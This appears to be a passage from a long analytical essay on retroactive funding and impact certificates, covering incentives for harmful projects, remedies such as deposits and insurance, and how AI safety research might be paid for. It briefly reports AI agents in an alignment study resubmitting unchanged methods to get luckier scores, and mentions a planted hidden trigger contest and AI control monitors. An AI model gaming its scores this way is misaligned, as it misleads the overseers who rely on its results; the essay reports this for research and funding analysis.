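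The funder may not like this new package, however. In the original example, the funder thought the project had a 10% chance of success, which made the project worth only 10, and was willing to take part because it would pay nothing for a failure. By its own estimate, the new package costs it nearly 17 on average. An advance payment also makes the funder rely on a forecast again, which it was trying to avoid. The package works best when the funder and the worker already agree that a project is promising, and the reward is mainly there to encourage effort.

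### Reputation and several buyers

When a funder can't commit itself to paying, workers have to rely on its record. A record of past payments is good evidence of honesty and competence, but weaker evidence that the funder will still want the same kind of work in three years. Filecoin has run three rounds, each larger than the last, which gives a team there some reason to expect a fourth. But Optimism had a longer record and larger rounds before its strategy changed. A worker should therefore also look at how the funder makes its money and who can change its plans.

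Relying on several funders spreads the risk that one will no longer buy. If five independent funders each had an even chance of still buying, the chance that at least one would buy is 97%. The five in the 2024 ACX market offered much less protection because their purposes differed. An animal welfare charity might have had one likely buyer among them, and a project on AI deception two or three. Funders' finances may also be linked, as they were when FTX's collapse disrupted funding across the effective altruism movement.

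## Projects that could do harm

The most a retroactive funder can do to penalize a harmful project is pay it nothing. Backers therefore gain when a project turns out well but can ignore most of the harm when it turns out badly.

Suppose a project costs 2 to run and has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 30 units of harm. Its expected value is −10 even before the running cost, so nobody should run it. But suppose a retroactive funder pays whatever a good result is worth.

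| | Effect on the world | Payment | Backer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes well | +10 | 10 | +8 |
| It goes badly | −30 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | −10 | 5 | +3 |

Anyone who can run the project for less than 5 makes a profit on average, however large the possible harm. If the bad outcome were −3,000 instead of −30, the backer would still expect to make 3.

The funder may never notice the harm, because nobody asks it to buy the bad results. If backers run ten projects like this, on average five will produce good results worth 50 in total, and the funder will pay 50 for them. The other five will do 150 units of harm.

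Alexander gives a similar example on Astral Codex Ten. A malaria project in Senegal costs $1 million and produces $5 million of benefit, but has a 25% chance of causing cancer and doing $100 million of harm. He puts its expected value at −$20 million. An investor who cared only about money would still back it, because the average payment would be $3.75 million.

### The published argument

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt described this problem in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They point out that certificates for a disastrous project end up worth the same as certificates for one that achieved nothing. A certificate can therefore be expensive even if everyone agrees it funds a bad idea, as long as the project might turn out well.

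The greatest concern is about work on threats to humanity's survival and efforts to recruit people to effective altruism. A virology experiment can go wrong, a clumsy campaign can put people off a cause, and an article can draw attention to dangerous information. It may currently be impossible to make much money from such projects, so a certificate market would give people a new reason to start them.

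Having several possible buyers protects an honest worker if one funder drops out, but it also helps the backers of a harmful project if a careful funder refuses to buy. A certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder will pay, so four funders who refuse to buy don't lower the price if a fifth is still willing to pay it.

Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of misjudging the example project and paying 10 for a good result. With one funder, the backer receives 1 on average, less than the cost of 2. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one would misjudge the project rises to 67%, and the backer receives about 3.4 on average.

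Grants have a similar weakness, since one enthusiastic funder can pay for a project that everyone else considers harmful. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think certificates make this much worse. A grant-maker has to believe beforehand that the project is a good idea, but an investor in certificates may only want a profit, and the eventual buyer sees a project that has already gone well.

That buyer may not exist yet. In an example from the discussion under the post, investors who see a 10% chance that some future funder will pay $1 billion for a certificate would value it at about $100 million, ignoring interest. Drescher, whose team was building a certificate market at the time, replied that very few investors would put significant money into a project unless major funders had already said they wanted that kind of work. The later trials support this, because investors were hard to attract even when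 the organisers had named the likely buyers. But those trials involved tens of thousands of dollars, and investors might accept longer odds if funders were spending billions.

Critics can't correct the price by short selling. Short sellers make money when a price is too high, but 5 is an accurate forecast of what the funder will pay for the example project. Someone who sold certificates for 4 because the project was harmful would lose money on average.

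The people who set up these markets have the same incentive. If a market does a lot of good, its founders might sell certificates for having created it, but they wouldn't have to pay for any harm it caused. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want funders to support setting up impact markets only through grants, not by buying certificates. Drescher's team had accepted entries about impact markets in its first contest. It offered to exclude them in future, but objected that a complete ban would also prevent it from rewarding people who solved safety problems.

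### Five remedies

Each of the main proposals would make the example project unprofitable if everyone applied it perfectly. In the table, the project still costs 2.

| Remedy | Backer's average profit | Who has to judge the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | Nobody |
| Pay only if the value expected at the start was positive | −2 | The funder, afterwards |
| Refuse anything that could have gone badly | −2 | The funder, afterwards |
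| Require a deposit of 10 | −2 | Whoever sets the deposit |
| Require full insurance | −12 | The insurer, beforehand |
| Screen projects before they enter | −2 | The screener, beforehand |

### Paying for the value expected at the start

Drescher proposed that funders value a project at the lower of what a reasonable person would have expected it to be worth at the start and what it turned out to be worth. The example project had an expected value of −10, so it would earn nothing even if it went well.

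Taken literally, this rule also underpays safe projects. For example, a project with an even chance of doing 10 units of good or none has an expected value of 5.

| Rule | Average payment, harmful project | Average payment, safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the value that resulted | 5 | 5 |
| Pay the value expected at the start, whatever happens | 0 | 5 |
| Pay the lower of the two | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pay the value that resulted, if the expected value was positive | 0 | 5 |

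The second rule gives workers no reason to make the project succeed. The last rule avoids that problem and looks best here, but it overpays projects that only just pass. If the possible harm were 9 instead of 30, the expected value would be +0.5 and the average payment would still be 5, so backers would be willing to spend 2 on a project worth 0.5. To prevent this, the funder would have to reduce the reward for success to 1, and calculating that figure would require knowing the size and probability of a harm that never happened.

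So this remedy brings back the forecasting that retroactive funding was meant to avoid, and the funder has to do it after learning the result, which makes hindsight bias a serious problem. Even if it cost nothing, the example project would have been worth running only if its chance of success was above 75%. A judge who has just watched it succeed may well put that chance at 80% when it was really 50%, and pay the full 10. The funder could write down its forecast before the work starts, but then it would be doing much of a grant-maker's job.

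Investors also have to believe that funders will follow the rule. They will still back the project if they see more than a 40% chance that some funder will ignore the rule or misjudge the odds. For a project that costs only 0.1, such as a short article, a 2% chance is enough. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect many funders to prefer a much simpler rule, such as buying whatever they like. Drescher thinks the idea is intuitive enough to explain in a sentence: the work must look good and "non-risky before the action takes place."

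The certificate also has to describe the work precisely. Otherwise, someone could start a safe project and later add a dangerous one under the same certificate. Drescher replied that a certificate for one project doesn't cover a different one. That is true of a certificate for a particular paper, but Ofer pointed out that a certificate for founding an organisation could cover almost anything the organisation later did.

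### Refusing anything that could have gone badly

A stricter funder could refuse to pay for any project that might have done serious harm. It would then have to decide only whether harm was possible, not how likely it was. Alexander thinks this is probably easier than predicting whether a project will work, though he admits it "softens the benefit" of certificates.

But funders using this test would turn away some very good projects. A project with a 99% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 30 units of harm has an expected value of 9.6 units, but it would fail. In some fields, hardly any projects would pass. Ofer believes that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe for humanity also have a substantial chance of causing one.

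Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* advises against retroactive funding wherever significant harm is possible, because a private system that anyone can join cannot impose penalties. One commenter under the post similarly suggested keeping the most dangerous fields out of certificate markets while letting them fund education or health. This would keep most of the benefit if somebody can decide which fields are too dangerous.

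### Deposits

The commenter harsimony suggested that participants put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. If the example project costs 2, any deposit above 6 makes it unprofitable. A deposit of 30, equal to the possible harm, would make the backer's interests match everyone else's.

Good projects could still go ahead in principle. A project with a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 30 units of harm has an expected value of 6, or 4 after costs. With a deposit of 30, its backer would still expect to make 4. But if the deposit earned no interest for three years and the backer could make 10% a year elsewhere, tying up the money would cost about 7.5. That is more than the expected gain, so the project wouldn't happen. Few freelancers could raise a deposit of 30 anyway.

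Somebody also has to decide how large the deposit should be. Basing it on each project's possible harm would require a forecast for every project. harsimony instead proposed starting with a small deposit and raising it until harmful projects became rare enough. That could work for frequent, minor harms, but trial and error is too dangerous a way to set deposits for work on engineered viruses.

Another commenter worried that traders would move to a rival market with no deposits, but was persuaded when others replied that the charities buying the certificates wouldn't follow the traders there. That reply is weaker if even one rich funder is less careful than the rest.

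dwddao and colleagues mention a related idea, "allocation bonds", in which early funders stake money on their choices and lose it if the projects turn out to be ineffective. They still list harmful projects as an unsolved problem for retroactive funding.

### Insurance

With insurance, backers don't need to have the whole deposit themselves. Payor suggested a policy that pays out if a certificate's value turns negative. Insurers would also have to own certificates for good work that were valuable enough to outweigh the harm they had insured. In another version, everyone selling a certificate would need a policy covering all the harm the project did, and a trusted board would judge that harm afterwards.

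A fair premium for the example project would be 15, half of the possible harm of 30, so nobody would run it. The premium for the project with a 10% chance of harm would be 3, and its backer would still expect to make 4. Insurance is the most attractive of these remedies because the forecasting is done by people who lose money if they are wrong, and the board only has to judge harm that has already happened.

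Backers would have to buy the policy before the project starts, when many haven't yet thought about selling a certificate. A policy bought after the project has succeeded would cost almost nothing and would not deter anyone.

Competition between insurers also recreates the original problem, because the most optimistic one offers the lowest premium. If an insurer wrongly believes that the example project has only a 5% chance of doing harm, it will charge 1.5, and the backer can expect a profit of 1.5. Insurers that often make this mistake will go bankrupt. But as one commenter noted, this offers little protection against rare catastrophes, which nobody in the market has experienced before. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the insurer before it had paid for more than a fraction of the damage.

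### Screening

Market organisers can refuse to list dangerous projects. Drescher's team ran its market on its own server and could hide or delete any certificate. The team also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to review entries. The organisers of the 2024 ACX market planned to remove any project that risked severe harm before investors saw it.

Screening is the only one of these remedies that can stop a project before anyone puts money into it, but it also takes the most forecasting. Drescher estimated that if one project in ten succeeds, funders who look only at successes have a tenth of the work. Screening gives up some of that saving, because someone has to check all ten projects. Checking for danger should take less time than a full review, but as Alexander points out, the organisers would need to be good at it.

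The screeners also need to be independent. Deleting a certificate costs its investors money, and organisers who earn fees or prestige from a busy market may hesitate to do it. If the market runs on a blockchain that nobody controls, deletion may be impossible.

### Prizes, votes, companies and grants

Other ways of paying for success have the same asymmetry. In Optimism's rounds, voters could give a harmful project nothing, but they couldn't penalise it. Prize organisers don't charge losing teams for damage they cause while competing. Organisers can write safety requirements into the rules, as the World Health Organization did for the pneumococcal vaccine, but these may cover only the finished product and not risky experiments. Drescher argued that long-running prizes "don't routinely seem to cause catastrophes". That is fair evidence about ordinary prizes, but weaker evidence about prizes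 for dangerous work, because better film recommendations and farm machinery were unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

Investors in start-ups also have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put in. Some commenters thought it unfair to demand more of charitable projects, especially since laws such as those on pollution apply to both. Cotton-Barratt replied that a start-up usually grows if its work is good and stops if it's bad, and that people it harms can sue. He was more worried about projects whose effects last even if nobody continues the work, such as publishing dangerous information.

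Grant-makers have an advantage because they can refuse a project before it starts, and they gain nothing by gambling on it. But they can still be wrong about a project's chances. A grant-maker who thought the example project had an 80% chance of success would put its expected value at +2 and might fund it.

Ofer asks which projects would happen only because a certificate market exists. No grant-maker chose to fund these projects, so he expects a larger share of them than usual to be harmful. They would also include good projects that grant-makers never heard of or couldn't evaluate, and funding those is the main reason for having the market. Nobody has measured the balance between the harmful projects and the good ones.

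### Actual cases

There appears to be no documented case of a project that did serious harm because its backers hoped to sell a certificate or win a retroactive award. The closest is the tea.xyz spam, but its harm was an inevitable by-product of cheating, whereas Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worried about honest projects that might go badly wrong.

The lack of disasters is only weak evidence that the method is safe, because trials of impact certificates have been small and cautious. The organisers of Manifund's 2023 trial chose forecasting partly because it seemed less risky than AI or biotechnology. A member of Drescher's team thought the riskiest entry in its first contest might be an essay on the future of nuclear war, because it could conceivably give someone dangerous ideas. He hadn't yet read it closely, and thought it might also be the most valuable.

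A commenter asked Ofer for a real example of well-meaning people causing harm by going ahead with something that others had rejected. Ofer suggested that if COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory that was trying to prevent pandemics, many other people may have considered similar experiments and decided against them. The commenter wasn't convinced that such a laboratory's motives would have been altruistic. Even if Ofer's guess were right, the example would not involve a retroactive reward.

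## What this means for funding AI safety research

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing harm through faults, misuse or goals their makers didn't intend. Retroactive funders need a result to judge before they can pay for it. Some results appear within hours, such as whether a training method makes a model less deceptive on a test. But the field's largest aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and if it succeeds, nobody may ever know whose work was responsible.

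Suppose a line of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Out of 100 possible futures, 91 turn out well with the research and 90 without it. The research makes the difference in only one of those 91, but a funder looking back sees no catastrophe in any of them. If the funder rewards everyone who worked on safety whenever things turn out well, useless work earns as much as useful work. Carbon credits have a milder version of this problem, because a forest fund can compare protected forests with unprotected ones.

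The funder therefore has to pay for something it can observe earlier. The times in this table are rough.

| Kind of work | What a funder can observe | When | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a model | Somebody else reproduces it | Days or weeks | Whether anyone would have exploited it |
| Reducing a measurable failure | Test scores | Hours to months | Whether the gain lasts in stronger models |
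| Benchmarks and tools | Other people use them | A year or two | Whether the users made better decisions |
| Hardware for checking what AI chips are doing | A working device | Years | Whether anyone will install it |
| Theory, and study of models' inner workings | Other researchers build on it | Years | Whether it applies to future systems |
| Policy research | A government or company acts on it | Years | Whether it would have acted anyway |

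Even when other people use a project's work, that use can be hard to see. FutureSearch, which forecasts what safety projects would achieve with different amounts of funding, lowered many of its estimates in July 2026 because governments and AI companies seldom credit outside work in official documents. It notes that many of these organisations already use tools from the research group Transluce privately, but its forecast was low because the predicted outcome required two organisations to name the tools in a published evaluation. These are predictions, not a count of what companies do, but they suggest that a retro funder who relied on public citations would underpay toolmakers. The funder could instead have an independent assessor ask companies, in confidence, which tools they use and what they would do without them.

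### What funders have tried

Retroactive payment for safety research exists on a small scale. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, the researcher Max Harms (2026) promised at least $200,000 through a fund he runs for work on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. About half the money would go to ordinary grants and half to prizes for finished work. Grants would get projects started, and prizes would support them once the work had proved to be good. Prizes need no application, and he expects that they will sometimes buy more research per dollar, because many people think about a problem in the hope of winning.

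Harms gave out $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in all. His *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026) calls the awards "more ad-hoc than I'd like" and says they represent one person's view. He hopes to make later prizes regular, predictable and large, and planned to award more than $60,000 in December.

One prize of $14,000 went to Rubi Hudson for a paper on designing goals that accept updates, which Harms considers perhaps the clearest recent advance. The paper came out in 2025, before the fund existed, so the money can't have caused it. Harms admits in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) that he missed the paper when it first appeared. Waiting before awarding prizes is therefore useful in practice, since even a specialist can overlook important work for months. But when a prize doesn't take applications, an author whom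 the judge never notices gets nothing.

Harms passed over some of the most important contributors to the subject, including Paul Christiano, because he wanted his limited money to go to people who were less established and still working on it. This makes sense as a way to support careers, but it fails as a division of credit because upstream contributors get nothing, however much the winners relied on their work.

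Other funders have announced prizes in advance. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 in two contests, one on corrigibility and one on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere. The organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000 and reserved larger prizes for exceptional entries. They received 118 entries, gave seven winners between $5,000 and $16,000 each, and gave five others $1,000 each. The prizes were for research proposals, so the judges still had to predict which ideas would work.

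One of the seven, Thane Ruthenis, won $11,000. According to FutureSearch, he was still an independent alignment researcher in 2026 and had raised about $52,000 on Manifund. The prize evidently went to somebody with a lasting interest in the subject, but it is much harder to establish whether his winning proposal led to anything or whether he would have done the same work without the prize.

The FTX Future Fund ran a far larger contest that never paid out. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead told entrants in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that payment was now very unlikely and suggested they save their work for another foundation's contest.

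Prizes are easiest to judge when the organisers already know the answer. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel planted a hidden trigger in an AI model and challenged people to find it, so each entry was either right or wrong. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers $20,000 for the best work on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline in May 2027. It accepts experiments, predictions and proposals for rules of conduct, so its judges will have to compare very different kinds of work. Follow-on funding for winners also makes the contest partly a way to choose grant recipients.

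Small prizes may be most useful for this. In a comment on OscarD's post, Austin, who has worked on such contests, argues that people overestimate the importance of a large prize and don't put enough weight on pursuing potential entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thinks Astral Codex Ten's book review contest found good writers, while some of Open Philanthropy's much larger essay prizes were less successful. This is his impression, and he gives no figures.

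### How well people judge safety research

A funder who can't rely on a test or a known answer has to rely on judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this. It tests whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. A model wrote the proposals in groups, and all the proposals in a group answered the same research question. Four experienced researchers scored each proposal in a group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

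Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, it rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of them. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and most models did no better than they might have by chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

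A funder should pay as much attention to the 53% as to the 77% that people quote as the human score. The 92 pairs are the clear cases, but a funder has to set an award for every project, including those on which confident experts would disagree and those about which nobody is confident. The rise from 53% to 68% is more useful, because any panel can copy the method of letting judges talk before they settle their scores and giving less weight to opinions they aren't sure of. Some of the disagreements had simple causes, such as one judge having misread the proposal.

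One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, which is the kind of comparison most funders face.

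*How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (Harms, 2026) describes one judge's process in unusual detail. Harms read more than 100 applications and quickly noted how promising each one was. He then had Claude assess 93 of them separately, using criteria Harms had written. Their verdicts matched on 73%, but a judge who rejected every application would have agreed with Harms more often, because he had rejected about three quarters of them.

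Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in about a fifth of cases. After a closer look, Harms, a specialist, changed his mind and agreed with Claude on 13% of all the applications. Claude's assessment changed to match his on 4%, after he had added to its instructions. Claude wasn't a fully independent check, because it was applying his criteria and could see some of his replies to applicants. But the check cost little, and a judge of finished work could use it too.

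Harms also found that publishing his opinions made it easier to game his judgment. Some applicants cited his work in ways he thought were superficial, and he suspected they had learned from AI tools what he would like to read. In two of these cases, Claude's assessment was that the applicant was promising, and Harms couldn't get it to change that assessment.

All of this evidence concerns plans. There appears to be no similar test of how well experts judge finished safety research several years later, which is the judgment a retro funder would rely on. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), a manager publicly reconsidered a $200,000 grant to Manifold, a prediction-market company. He knew the team had done as well as he had hoped or somewhat better, yet he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value. Charitable money had become scarcer in the meantime, so the same $200,000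 could now have paid for something more valuable.

Funders could judge papers more cheaply by their citations, which requires no experts. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, fitting a straight line to each paper's total over time. A paper whose total goes from 10 to 20 to 30 in successive periods scores 10, and one that goes from 40 to 42 to 44 scores 2. But this measures how much attention a paper gets, and an AI paper can get attention for making models more powerful, which a safety funder may not want to reward. Authors could also cite one another's papers for money, as the tea.xyz spammers linked their packages.

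Reviewers at the new Alignment Journal might be better judges of finished work. The journal pays them and publishes a summary of their views with each paper. A funder could use those summaries to make a shortlist at almost no cost, but would still need to reassess the papers a few years later, because reviewers see a paper before anyone has had much chance to use it.

### Paying for a measured improvement

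Paying for results is much easier when there is a good test for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show how much can be done with such tests. They studied ten alignment failures, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five AI agents invented training methods, tried them on a small model and compared results. Each attempt used one chip for about half an hour.

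They scored a method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed on each test:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Each method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five tests. With two tests, that is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on the other scores 40%, but a method that closes 90% on one and nothing on the other scores zero. An ordinary average would have given the second method 45%, so using the geometric mean removes much of the reward for improving on only one test.

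For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider trials helped on larger models and in almost all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked on only one test, the gains didn't carry over. A funder who plans to pay for lower failure rates should therefore use several different tests and keep at least one secret.

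The agents still tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. This trick would also work in a contest between people. If chance typically moves a score by 3 points either way, the best of ten runs of the same method will score about 4.6 points above the method's true average. A funder can remove this advantage by retesting the leading entries and paying based only on the new scores.

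Only seven of the failures had ideas from human researchers for comparison. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, excluding chips, running five agents for the full 48 hours costs less than paying one human researcher for an eight-hour day. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour each, or about $960 in total, while a researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

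At those prices, a generous prize for better scores could attract thousands of automated entries and pay far more than the improvement cost to make. A funder may do better to pay for the computing itself for this kind of work. Good tests are scarcer than better scores. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious technical and conceptual shortcomings. Test-builders are in the same position as the maker of software tool A. Every method that improves a score depends on their work, but a prize for the best score pays them nothing.

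The formula approach also becomes practical here, because a funder can test what each combination of contributions would have achieved. Suppose one person supplies a method's training examples, another its training objective and a third a final adjustment to the model. If each test takes half an hour, the funder could test all seven combinations of one or more parts in three and a half hours and calculate exact Shapley values, though it would have to repeat the runs to average out chance.

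Repeating measurements of a contribution matters when payment depends on them. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their own system one at a time, which gives each part's leave-one-out value. Removing the agents' shared forum lowered the score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each condition only once and treat the results as only suggestive, so these values would be a poor basis for payment.

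This approach covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Rare or new failures have no test, so a funder who paid only for measured results would pull researchers away from looking for them. The study also didn't check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks.

### Who funds and who grades

AI companies pay for a good deal of the research meant to check their products. The Alignment Project, an international programme led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has backing from Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million to the project, roughly a fifth of the total (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes another fund of more than $10 million that leading developers set up with philanthropists.

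Company money is less worrying when someone else chooses what to fund, as a public body does in the Alignment Project. It is more worrying when one company supplies the money, the model and the scores. In the study of automated researchers, which came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. The team reported the cheating, tested the methods on other developers' models and published its code, so outsiders can check the work. But if money had depended on the scores, a funder would have wanted the kind of audit that worked in Gujarat, with independent graders whom the company neither chose nor paid.

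OscarD suggests that AI company employees who want to donate could endow a prize with clear criteria and independent judges. Researchers who would hesitate to take a grant from these employees might accept such a prize. He also proposes limiting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because staff at those companies are less likely to care about the cash.

Research can make AI both safer and more powerful. Harms won't fund work that he expects to noticeably speed up AI capabilities. He can enforce that rule when he reviews a grant application, but by the time he considers a prize, the author has usually published. Refusing to pay at that point no longer protects anyone, though announcing the refusal may steer people who are choosing their next project. Prizes for test scores need a similar rule. The automated researchers had to discard methods that made a model less capable,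 but those checks would not have ruled out a method that made a model much more capable.

As OscarD points out, a prize for the first or best result gives researchers a reason to hide early findings from rivals. Several teams may then waste time on the same failed approach. Smaller prizes for partial results and useful failures can help if winners have to share what they learned. Some findings, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a weapon, are too dangerous to publish. A judge who looks only at public work would miss them, so the funder needs to accept confidential submissions.

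### Researchers who can't wait

Many safety researchers work alone or in small groups and have no savings to live on. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) describes offering new grantees roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry. If the industry salary were $150,000, a year's grant would be $105,000. If the funder instead offered a prize, paid a year later, with a one-in-four chance of winning, a researcher who was indifferent to risk and could borrow at 10% would want the prize to be about $462,000. The $14,000 that Hudson won equals about seven weeks of the grant.

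Prizes of that size can't replace a salary, but they can top up a grant or encourage someone with a job to write up an idea. Hudson's new research group had also received $20,000 from Harms's grant round, which attracted requests for about $2.5 million and gave eight applicants a total of $132,000.

OscarD argues that a donor whose investments are growing quickly can afford much bigger rewards by waiting, perhaps more than twice as big. If $10,000 grows by 25% a year, it is worth about $19,500 after three years, while a researcher who can borrow at 10% would accept about $13,300 then in place of $10,000 now. Both the donor and the researcher could gain. But the researcher has to be able to borrow and trust that the donor's investments will grow as planned. If the donor's wealth is in AI company shares, a fall in their price could eliminate both the gain and the money for the prize.

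OscarD also hopes that more advanced AI can judge the work later, which would save experts' time now. *TASTE* suggests that a funder shouldn't commit to an AI judge yet. The funder could promise to pay on a fixed date and leave open how much its human judges will use AI.

### How the large funders pay now

The largest safety funders pay almost entirely in advance.

| Funder or programme | Amount | What the money depends on |
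|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, to the research group Resolution | $160 million | $108 million is unconditional; $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.3 million | Evaluators' estimates, and in some cases other donations |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Review of proposals |
| FAR.AI | $12 million | Nomination by an expert |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 so far | $207,000 | Proposals for $132,000; finished work for $75,000 |

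The Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in early 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute puts the total support at £27 million. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Four Canadian projects in the scheme get up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a more elaborate method. Each of twelve evaluators estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and how quickly that falls as the organisation gets more money. An evaluator might value one group's first $100,000 at 5 per dollar and its next $100,000 at 2, and a second group's first $100,000 at 3. With $200,000 to give, the evaluator would fund each group's first $100,000. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, then decides how far to defer to each evaluator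 and can adjust the final sums.

The evaluators worked in three panels, which often reached very different conclusions. One panel recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another recommended $1,561,000. The panels may have disagreed less than these figures suggest, because money from one panel reduces the need for money from another. Still, the size of a grant can depend heavily on who reads the application.

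Some groups received money while the evaluators were still at work, which helps people who can't wait but can lead to overpayment. The early payments exceeded the final recommendations by $590,000 in total. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, received $235,000 early and a final recommendation of $85,000. Another $9.7 million of the recommended money depended on the recipients attracting donations from other people. Support from other donors is some evidence of quality, but this condition also rewards skill at fundraising.

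Resolution's conditional $52 million works in a similar way. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money depends on successful hiring and a need for computing power, both of which are inputs. These conditions protect the funder from paying for staff who are never hired, but they don't measure whether the research has made AI safer. That may be sensible for an organisation this new. The grant was confirmed six weeks after Resolution's first conversation with the funder, and a result worth rewarding could be years away.

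Checking results would also take time that funders don't have. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that the organization has limited capacity to evaluate researchers, so it considers only those nominated by experts. Funders do look at an applicant's record, but a new grant pays for the next project, even if the last one was worth more than the applicant received for it.

### Matching the payment to the work

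These are the arrangements that seem to fit best.

| Kind of work | How to pay | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Bounty on published terms | Returnable deposits and confidential reports |
| Reducing a measured failure | Pay for computing, or a prize scored on hidden tests | Retest the leading entries |
| Benchmarks and tools | Grant to build, reward for later use | Confirm private use independently |
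| Hardware for checking AI chips | Purchase commitment | Independent testing |
| Theory, and study of models' inner workings | Grant, with awards some years later | Several judges and a published schedule |
| Policy research | Grant | Review the record before renewing |
| Work that could be dangerous | Grant after a safety review, or nothing | Decide before the work starts |

Hardware is the strongest case for fixing the reward in advance. One proposal is to refit data centres with devices that let them run AI models but not train new ones, so that countries could check that their rivals had stopped training. OscarD suggests a commitment to buy a set number of these devices, or a prize for a prototype that meets targets for cost and quality. Engineers can test a device, several companies could build one, and nobody needs to know beforehand which design will work. Such a device would have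 few ordinary customers, so a funder's promise could affect whether anyone develops it. As with the pneumococcal vaccine, the funder would have to specify the quantity as well as the quality, or it might get one good prototype without the factory needed to make more.

AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it has bad intentions, is nearly as suitable. Organisers could run a contest for a monitor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's harmful actions with a minimum reliability and a maximum cost. They would need to write new attacks for the final test, because entrants could otherwise train their monitors to recognise the published ones.

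Benchmarks and tools need both upfront grants and payments after their results are known. If a tool costs $60,000 to build, a grant can cover that, and the funder can set aside another $60,000 to pay out over three years if other people rely on it. The grant gives the builder an income, and the later payments are a reason to fix bugs and answer questions after the grant ends, which an ordinary grant seldom pays for. The funder should count only users it knows are genuine, and pay more for evidence that the tool changed a company's decision than for downloads.

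Research on models' inner workings is harder to plan for. Finding a secret planted in a model makes a good puzzle, but OscarD warns that the field could change direction within a year and make a prize for a particular technique look irrelevant. A grant lets researchers change course. Later awards could go to the findings that other people turned out to need, including the tools and negative results behind them.

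For theory, OscarD considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", awarded only if a varied panel of researchers agreed that somebody had done it. He prefers smaller rewards along the way, because progress will probably come in many steps. A single prize would also give the last contributor money that earlier contributors partly deserved, and if the panel paid too early, people might trust a dangerous system. An annual award for work that is at least three years old would avoid the rush to declare alignment solved. It would need a panel large enough that applicants couldn't tailor their work to one judge's tastes, and enough money set aside at the start for researchers to believe that the third year's prize would be paid.

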